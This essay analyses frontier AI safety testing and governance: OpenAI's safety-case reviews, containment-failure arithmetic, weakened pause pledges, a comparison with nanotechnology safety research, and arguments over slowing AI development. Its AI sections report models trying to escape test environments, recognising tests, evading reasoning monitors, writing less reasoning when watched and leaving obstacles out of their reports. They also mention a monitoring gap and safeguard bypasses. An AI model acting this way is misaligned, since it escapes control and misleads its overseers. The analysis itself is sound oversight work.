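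*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already argued that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough, both to develop and to deploy. OpenAI added a description of who would check the argument and who could stop the run. 卜 explains the procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on a Chinese financial news site. Once the documentation is complete, a colleague looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent with a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team has to respond. Senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then examine the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Training stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. After a serious incident, the company publishes its findings.

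A training run is hard to defend in this way because the finished model doesn't exist yet. The evidence has to come from earlier models, unfinished versions and the containment around them. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 gives an idea of how strong the containment would have to be. The Free Press Journal reports that it tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs, in adversarial tests where it could not complete the task any other way. Suppose a training run included 100,000 such tasks. The model would make about 1,500 attempts to escape. If the containment failed in only one attempt in 1,000, the chance of at least one escape would still be

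1 − 0.999^1500, or about 78%.

For that chance to be below 5%, the containment could fail at most once in about 29,000 attempts. By the 3/n rule, a tester would need about 88,000 attempts without a failure to show that it met this standard. Real training tasks would lead a model to try to break containment much less often than these tests did, but a long training run may include far more than 100,000 tasks.

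Several layers of protection make the argument easier. If a sandbox and a monitor each missed one attempt in 200, and their failures were unrelated, both would miss the same attempt only once in 40,000. The tester could support the one-in-200 figure for each layer with about 600 attempts and no misses. But an agent able to escape the sandbox might also be able to avoid the monitor. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported a weakness in OpenAI's systems that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

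thezvi thinks OpenAI's guidelines, if fully implemented, would be "miles ahead" of current practice, though still too little for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also count an attempt at misconduct as an incident even if the safeguards stopped it. That seems right, since attempts are far more common than successes and so give a developer much more to learn from.

OpenAI seems to have adopted at least part of the proposal. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), OpenAI says it has introduced safety cases, trains its frontier models without live internet access, and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before release. These rules are stronger than those in force before July, and incidents did more to bring them about than any planned evaluation.

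### Results that don't bind

A company can be free to ignore a test result even if it is timely, clear and credible. The early safety frameworks were meant to prevent this. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the policies it compared set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 Anthropic removed its pledge to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would now stop development for lack of adequate safeguards only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

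The tests had not changed, but a finding that safeguards were inadequate now commits Anthropic to stopping only if it is well ahead of other developers. The old policy would have committed it to stopping regardless of its lead. There is a reasonable argument for the change, since a pause by one careful developer may just let a less careful one take the lead. But the pledge no longer applies when developers are close together, which is likely when competition is fiercest.

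OpenAI has had a similar exception since 2025. The company can relax its safety requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to 80,000 Hours. Its leaders can also reject recommendations from the internal group that oversees its safety framework, although a board committee oversees their decisions.

In a passage quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Dario Amodei defends Anthropic's record, writing that the company has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. thezvi replies that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't. Both can be true of a company whose decisions rest on judgement, so an outsider can't tell in advance which kind of decision the next test result will lead to.

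Companies also seem to respond differently to unclear results depending on the kind of test. When Anthropic could not rule out a dangerous ability in Opus 4, and OpenAI could not in Astra, each assumed the model had it and added safeguards. An unclear alignment result has had less effect. 80,000 Hours says that testers told OpenAI they could not tell whether Astra was safe, partly because the model wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it, and that OpenAI released it anyway. The account is second-hand and doesn't name the testers, and OpenAI could point to its added monitoring. But it fits the later release of GPT-6.2 Astra. According to OpenAI's own report, which thezvi examines, that model recognised tests more often than GPT-6 Astra, was better at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests, and more often left out known obstacles when reporting on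 its work.

The last of these resembles one of the faults for which OpenAI had scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra less than two months earlier. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, so the fault may have been much milder in GPT-6.2 Astra. But OpenAI has not published a limit, so nobody outside the company can say how dishonest a model has to be before OpenAI withholds it.

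These cases are a selected and largely self-reported sample. Companies have much more reason to announce that they paused for safety than that they saw a worrying result and carried on. Incidents become known when a victim notices them or a developer looks for them. The Free Press Journal, citing Axios, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases, many of them not public, in which models had acted in ways that independent evaluators would consider problematic. Most had caused no known harm outside the companies. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised actions after reviewing its own agents' activity.

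Counting only announced changes also leaves out results that influenced a decision without altering it, such as a good score that made a company confident enough to release on schedule. A fairer count would need a record of every significant result and the decision that followed. OpenAI's guidelines would produce part of this record, because they provide for written dissents and for auditors with enough access to check the safety case. An auditor could then count how often reviewers used the veto and how often a dissent proved right about a run that went ahead.

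## What does the record of nanotechnology safety research suggest?

Nanotechnology has a longer record of safety findings, and of the decisions that followed them, than AI does. From about 2000, companies sold products containing new materials while scientists were still working out how to tell whether those materials were dangerous. In 2006, a group of leading researchers published deadlines for filling the gaps in knowledge. The last deadline passed in 2021, so we can now check how many the field met.

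### Why small particles are hard to judge

Engineered nanomaterials are deliberately made with particles or structures about 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre) across. *Two Decades of Nanotoxicology*, a 2026 review, attributes their unusual properties to quantum effects and their large surface area relative to their volume. The gold in a ring hardly reacts with anything, for example, but gold nanoparticles are strong catalysts.

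Some geometry shows how quickly the surface comes to matter. Take a sphere d nanometres wide and count everything within half a nanometre of the outside as surface. The share of the material at the surface is

1 − (1 − 1/d)³

The share of a spherical particle's volume within half a nanometre of its surface is 0.3% for a particle 1,000 nanometres wide, 3% at 100 nanometres and 27% at 10. Dividing a 1,000-nanometre particle into 10-nanometre ones produces a million of them, with the same total mass and 100 times the surface area.

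Toxicologists usually measure a dose by its mass. If the harm depends on surface area, a mass limit that protects people from a coarse powder could allow a hundred times too much of a fine powder of the same material. Rasmussen, Sayre and colleagues (2025), in *25 years of research and regulation*, report that scientists still haven't settled whether mass, surface area or the number of particles is the best measure.

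A particle's shape also affects how harmful it is, so toxicologists can't judge a particle by its composition alone. Immune cells can clear short asbestos fibres from the lungs, but fibres 15 to 20 thousandths of a millimetre long cause lasting inflammation, according to *Nanotechnology in healthcare, and its safety and environmental risks*. Grinding the fibres down makes them much less harmful without changing their chemistry.

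Nanoparticles also make the tests less reliable. A dissolved chemical spreads evenly through a dish of cells, but particles may clump, sink onto the cells or float away from them. Some interfere with the chemicals that technicians use to read the result. Two laboratories can get different results from the same powder because they mixed it into the liquid differently.

### Products ahead of research

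In 2004 Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering published a report on the opportunities and uncertainties of nanotechnology. *Safenano celebrates the first ten years* (2016), a post by Britain's Institute of Occupational Medicine, calls it one of the first reports to bring together the emerging concerns. In 2005 the Woodrow Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, began an inventory of consumer products whose makers said they contained nanomaterials.

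In November 2006 Andrew Maynard, who advised the Wilson Center's nanotechnology project, and 13 other scientists set out five "grand challenges" with a 15-year timetable. *Hazard and risk assessment strategies for nanoparticle exposures* (Warheit, 2018) summarises them as instruments to measure exposure, ways to test toxicity, models to predict harm, ways to assess a product over its whole life, and research programmes to organise the work. *Scientists Present Five Grand Challenges Regarding Future NanoEHS Research* (Technology Law Source, 2006) reports that people at the launch asked whether the timetable could be faster and how to balance it against a rapidly growing market.

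The inventory shows what they were worried about. Vance, Kuiken and colleagues rebuilt it in *Nanotechnology in the real world* (2015), the source of the product counts below.

| Year | Products in the inventory | Safety research and rules |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 54 | Seventy experts meet in Spain to discuss how to test nanomaterials |
| 2006 | 356 | Maynard and colleagues set their deadlines |
| 2008 | 803 | Researchers find asbestos-like effects of carbon nanotubes in mice |
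| 2009 | 1,015 | Researchers estimate the cost of testing what is on the market |
| 2013 | 1,628 | A US agency recommends an exposure limit for carbon nanotubes |

By March 2015 the inventory had 1,814 products, more than thirty times the original number. Part of the rise reflects how hard its staff looked, and they collected no data in 2010 or 2011. The count also misses most computer chips, because their makers don't advertise them as nanotechnology. Vance and colleagues found that the makers of 49% of the products did not identify the nanomaterial, and that the makers of 71% gave too little information to support the claim that the product contained one. So the inventory is a rough guide to growth and better evidence of how little buyers and regulators could find out.

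Companies knew more but mostly didn't have to share it. *Engineered Nanoparticles in Consumer Products*, a 2011 article, says US manufacturers had to report using nanomaterials only if they were carbon nanotubes. Maynard noticed that some companies were dropping the word "nano" from their labels and websites.

Spending on safety began very low. According to the Wilson Center's *Nanotech Safety Needs Specific Government Risk Research Strategy and Funding*, Maynard estimated that the US government was spending $11 million a year on highly relevant risk research, about 1% of the more than $1 billion it spent on nanotechnology. He asked for at least $100 million over two years, and the Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, wanted at least that much every year. By 2010 about 5% of a $1.78 billion budget, or $89 million, went to health, safety and the environment. Some of this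 increase may come from a looser definition, since Maynard had counted only the most relevant projects.

### What it would cost to test everything

*The impact of toxicity testing costs on nanomaterial regulation* (Choi, Ramachandran and Kandlikar, 2009) examined whether industry could pay for toxicity tests, using the sizes and research budgets of 329 American nanotechnology firms. It estimated that testing every nanomaterial already on the market would cost between $249 million and $1.18 billion and could take as long as 53 years at the then-current rate of investment (Nanowerk, 2009).

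The cost estimate depends on how strict the tests are, and the time estimate depends on the share of its research budget that a firm spends on testing. If the 53-year estimate corresponds to the higher cost, the whole industry would be spending about $22 million a year. Spending ten times as much would cut the time to about five years, so much of the delay came from low spending rather than scientific difficulty. Legal Planet's *Getting Serious About Toxicity Testing* (2009) doubted that testing would ruin small firms, because large companies often hire them to do the development work and might share the cost.

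More funding would help only up to a point, though. Warheit estimates that a single long-term inhalation study costs about $2 million, and such a study in rats can take two years. Suppose one substance comes in ten sizes, five shapes and ten coatings. Testing all 500 versions this way would cost $1 billion, nearly as much as Choi and colleagues' upper estimate for testing the entire market.

Toxicologists therefore hope to sort nanomaterials into groups and predict the toxicity of one from tests on similar ones, as they already do for ordinary chemicals. They first had to learn which similarities matter for nanomaterials. Rasmussen and colleagues report that the OECD, which issues the test methods that many governments share, was still adding nanomaterials to its guidance on grouping in 2025.

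### Carbon nanotubes and titanium dioxide

Carbon nanotubes are sheets of carbon atoms rolled into very thin tubes. Because many are long and durable, like asbestos fibres, Maynard and his co-authors set a 2011 deadline for systematically investigating them and other fibre-shaped materials. In 2008, three years before that deadline, researchers reported that long carbon nanotubes injected into the abdomens of mice caused inflammation and scarring like that from long asbestos fibres, while short or tangled ones did not.

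The experiment didn't show that workers would breathe in enough long nanotubes to be harmed, or that the mice would develop cancer, but it was enough to change policy. The US Environmental Protection Agency finished its reporting rules for carbon nanotubes in September 2010. In 2013 the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health recommended a non-binding limit of one microgram per cubic metre of air, averaged over a working day.

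This is the best case in the record. Some people had worked with nanotubes for years before the limit, but few consumers had encountered them. Vance and colleagues found only 38 products that advertised nanotubes, and most carbon nanomaterials were embedded in solids. Carbon nanotubes now go into electric car batteries, and battery makers can use results that are more than a decade old. It helped that the scientists knew from asbestos what specific danger to look for.

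By contrast, food companies had used titanium dioxide, a white pigment labeled E171, for many years before anyone asked whether its smallest particles behave differently. Rasmussen and colleagues describe the general problem that older safety studies usually didn't consider the nanoparticles in materials that aren't officially nanomaterials.

The European Food Safety Authority once accepted E171 but later concluded that it could not rule out that the additive damages genetic material, and the EU banned E171 from food in 2022. Campagnolo and Fadeel (2026) note in *Insights in nanotoxicology* that national health agencies elsewhere have reached different opinions, and that Warheit has criticised the evidence behind the ban.

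Warheit worked for Chemours, a large producer of titanium dioxide, when he published his 2018 review, so his view needs some caution, but the disagreement is real. The review describes short-term tests that found little hazard from a very fine form of the pigment. One of them checks whether a substance causes mutations in bacteria, and Rasmussen and colleagues say this test does not work for nanomaterials, so its clean result is weaker evidence than it seems. The tests also used a different form from the one in food, and they were too short to show much about the effects of eating titanium dioxide for decades.

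The evidence needed to tell whether the pigment is harmful did not exist when food companies began using it, and it still doesn't. Europe may have let people eat a harmful additive for years, or it may have made food companies replace a harmless one.

### The 2006 deadlines

The next table compares some of the deadlines with what happened. Most of the outcomes come from Rasmussen and colleagues and from Warheit, who draws on a ten-year assessment by Maynard and Robert Aitken.

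| Goal | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Government research strategies | 2007 | Missed in the United States, where a full strategy appeared in 2012 |
| A cheap personal monitor for airborne nanomaterials | 2009 | Little significant progress on instruments by 2016 |
| A systematic study of fibre-shaped materials | 2011 | Partly met, with the main warning in 2008 |
| Validated screening tests using cells | 2011 | Only a few by 2025 |
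| Validated models of spread and harm | 2016 | Little progress by 2016, and no full check of the environmental models against field data by 2025 |
| Validated alternatives to animal tests | 2021 | Only a few by 2025 |

In 2009 the US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, found that the federal plan for nanotechnology safety research lacked the basic elements of a research strategy. The Council wrote its own strategy in 2012 and reviewed progress in 2013. According to Warheit's account of the 2013 review, a large amount of research had produced few usable answers because experimenters often gave cells or animals far higher doses than people would encounter in real life and watched them for too short a time.

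Another scientist, Krug, assessed more than 10,000 publications from 2000 to 2014. Many, if not most, described their particles too poorly for readers to know what was tested, and Warheit reports that Krug considered such results "totally meaningless". Krug also found that much of the lung inflammation in these studies was a general response to particles, not one specific to nanoparticles.

That finding bears on a Greenpeace campaigner's complaint, quoted by the World Economic Forum (2017), that people had spent too much time worrying about nanotechnology as a category and too little working out which things were dangerous. "We probably lost ten years because of this," he added. Maynard and Aitken's assessment was similar. IOM's *‘Safe handling of nanotechnology’ ten years on* reports that they saw the remaining problems as problems with new materials generally.

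The field did answer some questions. Studies of sunscreens found nanoparticles in the outermost layer of skin but only rarely in the blood, so healthy skin seems to be a good barrier. The OECD adapted several standard tests to nanomaterials and wrote new ones for measuring particle size and surface. Member countries accept one another's results from such tests, so a company doesn't have to repeat them in each market.

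The delay's effect on health is unknown, partly because adequate instruments are lacking. Rasmussen and colleagues say that tools for measuring nanoparticles in the environment usually can't distinguish manufactured ones from natural ones. Doctors could hardly trace a rise in lung disease to a product if nobody had measured who breathed it in. No disaster on the scale of asbestos has come to light. That is evidence against large, rapid effects, but weaker evidence against diseases that take decades to appear, as those from asbestos do.

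### How far the comparison with AI holds

In *Navigating the risks and benefits of AI*, published in The Conversation in October 2023, Maynard and a co-author argued that nanotechnology had largely been handled well because governments and companies involved campaigners, social scientists and other outsiders early. They thought none of this was happening with AI, since politicians were mostly consulting company heads and technical experts.

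This assessment of nanotechnology is much more favorable than the missed deadlines suggest, but it is compatible with them. Wide consultation produced partnerships, shared standards and a good deal of public trust, but not a personal monitor for airborne particles. If a government took the same approach to AI, people might become more willing to believe test results without the tests getting any better.

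*Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s. What can we learn?*, an essay on hype, argues that nanotechnology survived its exaggerated promises because long-term public funding gave useful products time to mature under other names, but it contains little about safety. Vermeer (2024), in the RAND study *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, chose nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering as precedents, but not nanotechnology.

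On the information gap, nanotechnology most resembles AI in its measurement problems. If a particle counter can't separate manufactured particles from natural ones, a safety officer can't be sure what a reading means. A low score on a dangerous-capability test is similarly unclear if testers can't tell a weak model from poor elicitation. In both fields, products came before safety research, which started late and small, and much of what was known stayed inside the companies. Expanding safety research is harder in AI because most of the money is private, whereas Congress could raise the safety share of a public nanotechnology budget.

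Krug's review also shows that a field can publish thousands of safety studies and learn little from them if the studies leave out basic details. For an AI test, the equivalent details are the exact model version, the tools and computing budget the model had, and whether its safeguards were on.

The missed deadlines are weaker evidence about how fast AI testing can go. Maynard and his co-authors were describing what they thought the world needed and asking for money, not forecasting what the research would achieve on its existing budget. Choi and colleagues' estimate of 53 years assumed that firms would keep spending at their 2009 rate. The record shows how slowly the knowledge arrived when nobody made it a priority, but it doesn't show that it had to be slow.

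The biggest difference between nanotechnology and AI is that safety results for nanomaterials stay useful for longer. A carbon nanotube of a given length and coating was the same in 2013 as in 2008, so the mouse experiment was still useful when the exposure limit came. Rasmussen and colleagues would qualify this, because particles change in the body and in the soil, and manufacturers keep inventing more complicated materials. But the older materials stay on sale, and results about them remain useful. At OpenAI's recent pace of a new flagship model every eleven weeks, about nine would come out during one two-year rat study, and a test result for the first might be of little use in assessing the ninth.

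Nanoparticles also can't recognise a test, as an AI model might. Toxicologists worry about unrealistic doses and badly mixed samples, but they don't have to consider whether a material seemed safe only because it was being tested.

Other differences make AI easier to study. Testers can copy a model exactly, so two laboratories can be sure they are examining the same thing, whereas nanotoxicologists often could not be. Most tests of a model also take hours or days, while lung scarring may take months to develop.

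Collingridge would have asked how easily people can undo a mistake with each technology. A company can shut down a model it hosts far faster than the EU could remove an additive from shops, but no one can recall downloaded weights or particles that have reached a river.

Unlike nanotechnology, AI can also do some of its own testing. Campagnolo and Fadeel expect machine learning to help nanotoxicologists find patterns and design safer materials, but warn that it can't make up for missing data, which has to come from cells and animals. Much of the data about an AI model comes from running it, which AI agents can do. Uplift studies such as Hong and colleagues' trial are an exception because they need data from people.

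## What have optimists and sceptics predicted since 2023, and how have the predictions fared?

Maynard and his co-authors set dates for their nanotechnology goals, so it was easy to see later which ones the field had missed. Assessments of AI safety research have seldom been as precise, but several made since 2023 implied predictions that can be checked against events up to December 2026.

### The hopes of 2023

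In September 2023, Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy, an early form of safety framework. The policy assumed that tests would show when a model had become dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards, and it committed the company to stop if those safeguards weren't ready. In November 2023, governments meeting at Bletchley Park in England agreed that they needed better tools for safety testing and more expertise of their own.

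The Bletchley plan has done fairly well, though slowly. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reported that Britain's institute was still "building capacity" fifteen months later. By the end of 2026, the institute had built Zero Energy and found ways around GPT-5.6's safeguards within hours. The scaling policies did worse. Test results led Anthropic and OpenAI to add safeguards, but in February 2026 Anthropic gave up its unconditional promise to stop.

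Others asked in 2023 for a pause in training. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says this "made little sense" then because nobody could say how to use the extra time. He argues that the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He may be right about alignment research, but measurement research didn't have to wait for stronger models. Psychologists had already worked out how to check whether a test is valid, and the benchmarks in which Bean and colleagues found many weaknesses dated from as early as 2018.

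### The doubts of 2024 and the reports that followed

In 2024 the sceptics were more prominent. Apollo Research called testing more an art than a science, and Barnett and Thiergart argued that no test could establish an upper bound on a model's ability. They also doubted that testers would get early warning of a dangerous ability, and Zero Energy gave no such warning, which supported their doubt. But the lack of an upper bound has affected decisions less than one might have expected, because developers who could not rule out a danger in Opus 4 and Astra assumed that it was there.

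Other sceptics doubted the danger itself. In 2024, Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed a Californian AI safety bill, arguing that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties. Nobody has reported such a disaster since, but the evidence on other dangers has changed. The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 classed the evidence on AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as only partial. By late 2026 the evidence on hacking was strong, because models had broken into real organisations. Agents had also left their test environments, though their developers regained control of them. The evidence on biological weapons was still mixed.

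Experts' forecasts were wrong in both directions. Experts greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, with or without AI, while AISI repeatedly underestimated how well models would do in hacking tests. A decision maker therefore can't correct for the errors by assuming that experts are too alarmed or too relaxed.

The 2026 edition of the international report concluded that tests before release don't reliably predict how a model will behave in use. In September, the Atlantic Council, a think tank, wrote in *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) that frontier AI was exposing the limits of testing systems and of how the United States governs new risks. The same month, Amodei wrote that slowing down could "greatly reduce the risk" of something going seriously wrong if it delayed models from reaching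 critical levels of ability by even a year or two.

| Date | Claim | What it implied | What had happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic: tests will show when a model needs stronger safeguards | Developers could go on training if they tested as they went | Tests led to safeguards on Opus 4 and Astra, but Anthropic weakened its promise to stop |
| November 2023 | Bletchley summit: governments should build testing capacity | Officials would not have to take companies' word | Eleven jurisdictions had taken a similar approach, but access was mostly voluntary |
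| January 2024 | Apollo Research: testing is more art than science | Results could not yet support detailed laws | The international network had published its first best-practice document, and audits had found serious faults in leading benchmarks |
| 2024 | Barnett and Thiergart: tests can't set an upper bound on ability | A low score could not prove a model safe | Anthropic and OpenAI had each released a model after failing to rule out a danger, with extra safeguards |
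| 2024 | Lofgren and others: little evidence of mass-casualty harm | California's bill was premature | No such harm, but strong evidence of hacking ability |
| January 2025 | *International AI Safety Report*: only partial evidence on the gravest risks | Governments would have to decide under uncertainty | Strong evidence on hacking, mixed evidence on biology |
| April 2025 | Amodei: Anthropic aims to detect most model problems through interpretability by 2027 | Scans might be ready in time for very powerful models | Not achieved, and Anthropic's published roadmap had no such goal |
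| Early 2026 | *International AI Safety Report 2026*: tests don't reliably predict behaviour in use | A good score would not settle a release decision | OpenAI's tests had missed misbehaviour that its staff then met in use |
| September 2026 | Atlantic Council: frontier AI is exposing the limits of testing | Testers were struggling to keep up | Two OpenAI models had solved AISI's hardest hacking test |
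| September 2026 | Amodei: an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk | Safety research mainly lacks time | Too early to judge |

Sceptics of the tests have the better record so far, but some of them made predictions that were hard to get wrong. "More art than science", for example, has no date or number attached, so it could hardly have turned out false within two years. Optimists mostly predicted that somebody would build an institution or adopt a policy, and this largely happened. They were less successful when they also predicted that the institution would have final authority or that the policy would survive competition.

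### Acting before the evidence is in

If the knowledge comes late, governments must decide without it. One side wants evidence before rules. Gavin Newsom, California's governor, gave this as a reason for vetoing the 2024 bill. In an article that year, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors wrote that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before policymakers commit heavily. Martin Casado, an investor at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants the case for any new rule to start from marginal risk, meaning the danger AI adds beyond what people can already do with tools such as web search.

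Casper and colleagues reply that demanding strong evidence can delay protection, because the available evidence is skewed. Companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in early 2023, for example, the company fixed the problem but never published a report that other researchers could learn from. Harms that are easy to measure also get more study, and there is no data on a danger that has never occurred, just as the space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before the launch that destroyed it.

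They also draw on the history of tobacco and fossil fuels, whose producers called for more research to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". This history is a good reason to ask who benefits from waiting, but it covers only cases where the danger proved real. Precaution can also be wrong. Europe's ban on titanium dioxide in food, for example, may have made manufacturers replace a harmless pigment.

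The most useful part of their argument distinguishes two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, such as by banning the release of certain models. Process rules require developers to follow certain procedures, such as registering a model, assessing its risks or reporting incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that poor understanding can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules at once, since those cost less and produce the missing information.

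They list 15 such measures and compare seven jurisdictions as of February 2025. By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine, while Britain and the United States had each adopted only one, a public testing institute. They also explain that companies may not write down dangers voluntarily because lawyers warn that an opponent in court can use the documents. If the law required every company to keep such records, and courts could compare them across companies, a careful company would no longer be at a disadvantage for keeping them.

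The two sides are closer on process rules than their rhetoric suggests, and could agree on many of them before they agree about the danger. Casper and colleagues note that Bommasani's group also called for a registry, incident reporting and monitoring, though without saying what regulators should do about them. Others who want evidence-based policy would protect outside researchers who bypass a model's safeguards in good faith, which usually violates the developer's terms of service.

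But a process rule doesn't guarantee good information. thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with a California law and kept another for its own use, and he doubts that anyone could write a requirement for risk reports that a determined company couldn't easily game. Process rules may therefore work best when outsiders can also compare the reports with the records behind them.

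Casado's test is harder to reconcile with the others because much depends on who has to pass it. Hong and colleagues' estimate for novices was compatible both with no uplift and with more than a doubling. That result isn't enough to justify a new rule if a regulator must prove that models add risk, or an unrestricted release if a developer must prove that its models don't double the risk. Marginal risk is the right thing to measure in both cases, but when the estimate is this imprecise, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof.

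### What an extra year or two could buy

Slowing development would let governments put off some of these choices until they knew more. Amodei would use the time for alignment, interpretability, testing and more careful operations, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He thinks the case for slowing down is stronger now than in 2023 because current models are a "gold mine" of insight into what can go wrong.

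Some of the missing research could easily be done in a year. If about 7% of people succeed without a model, as in Hong and colleagues' trial, a study needs roughly 300 to 400 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. That is four or five times as many as the trial had, but participants could work in several laboratories at the same time. In a year, researchers could also time skilled people on 900-hour tasks or check every problem in the main benchmarks.

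Slower progress would also make each test last longer. In the earlier example, a test that had to outlast 17 months of progress needed tasks 19 times as long as the best current horizon. If horizons doubled every eight months instead of every four, the factor would be 2^(17/8), or about 4.4. Starting from a 16-hour horizon, the tasks would take a person 70 hours instead of 300. Stopping all progress for six weeks and then resuming at full speed would reduce the factor only from 19 to 15. A lasting slowdown would therefore help tests much more than a short pause.

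Interpretability probably needs more than two extra years. A two-year delay would move Amodei's "country of geniuses" from 2026 or 2027 to 2028 or 2029, still before 2030, the earliest date he gave for reliable scans of models. AI systems might speed up interpretability research, but they would also speed up model development unless a rule prevented it.

Two years of work on today's models may also reveal less about later ones than Amodei hopes. If experiments on the models of 2023 were like experiments on bacteria, the models of 2026 might look equally primitive beside those of 2029. Safety researchers would have to show that their results carry over to stronger models, and they can't fully do that until those models exist.

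Some gaps would remain however much time researchers had, such as threats that nobody has imagined and the lack of an accident record like aviation's. More time would let researchers learn from small failures, but they would still have to guess how well those failures predict a large one.

Any slowdown would also have to last long enough. Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates how much several measures would delay the full automation of AI research and the automation of nearly all white-collar work in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. One measure is Amodei's proposed waiting period, during which a developer could not use a much more capable new model to improve its successors.

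| Measure | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to automating nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days, which Anthropic is trying | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are middle estimates from a model with very wide uncertainty, and the first row uses the generous assumption that the rule applies from January 2027 to every small improvement. Even so, the longest delay in the table is well under a year, about as long as AISI took to build a single test. Lifland favours pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to allow time for an agreement with China.

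### What the letter and the pauses showed

The industry has been more willing to prepare for a slowdown than to begin one. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked Washington to back work with other countries on tools, both technical and political, for controlling how fast AI advances (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). The signers, who included senior executives, wanted the tools in case a slowdown became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

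The open letter from frontier lab employees is good evidence that many insiders think a slowdown may be needed and that nobody yet has the means to manage one. It is weaker evidence that they want one now. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thezvi supports the letter's request, arguing that governments and companies can't improvise the necessary cooperation in a crisis.

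One missing tool is a way to measure the pace of AI development. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion piece, compares a speed limit on AI with the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which left out underground nuclear tests because other countries could not detect them from a distance. A data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. On ChinaTalk's podcast *ModelTalk*, the AI writer Nathan Lambert similarly argues that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still prefers pacing to a pause.

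A slowdown therefore depends partly on the science it is meant to help. Amodei's latest plan would block models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, so somebody would have to use tests to judge both. Lifland sees more promise in limiting the computing power that companies use for AI research. An inspector might struggle to verify such a limit, but wouldn't have to decide how dangerous a model is.

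Altman wants time for a different reason. After the attack on Hugging Face, he said that developers might have to pace AI so that society could "harden" against its new abilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). For cyberattacks, this means repairing software and replacing weak defences, which organisations can do without knowing exactly how dangerous the next model will be. Even a few months' delay could help them do this.

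The pauses of 2026 fit Altman's purpose better than Amodei's. They lasted weeks, and OpenAI sensibly spent most of the time on containment after its agents had escaped. The pauses show that a company can stop part of its work and carry on afterwards, but they are weak evidence of how much safety research a year-long pause would produce.

WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that at the end of November Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Nothing had gone wrong to prompt this, and Amodei promised to extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress on safety. Lifland estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues, though he suspects his model understates the effect.

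Amodei called six weeks substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another, or more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If those figures are right, the United States could not slow down alone for an extra year or two without losing its lead. He proposes using export controls to widen the lead over three to five years, then negotiating limits. But he also fears that a swarm of misaligned agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months, so the negotiations might start too late.

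The New Indian Express describes a preprint that models a race between two rivals, in which the one behind sprints if the leader pauses. In that model, the rivals can escape the race if the one behind becomes more worried about catastrophe, but not if it runs short of chips. If that holds for the United States and China, evidence of danger that testers in both countries could reproduce might do more to help a slowdown than another export restriction.

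### Pace, and how much knowledge is enough

Some optimists and sceptics disagree about how fast the science will progress, and others about how much it needs to achieve. Waiting can settle the first kind of dispute. For example, if reliable scans of a model's internals exist in 2030, the optimists about interpretability will have been right.

Waiting won't settle the second kind, as a simple calculation shows. Let p be the chance that a model is dangerous, H the harm of releasing a dangerous model, and C the cost of holding back a harmless one. Holding the model back is the better choice when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means when

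p > C / (C + H).

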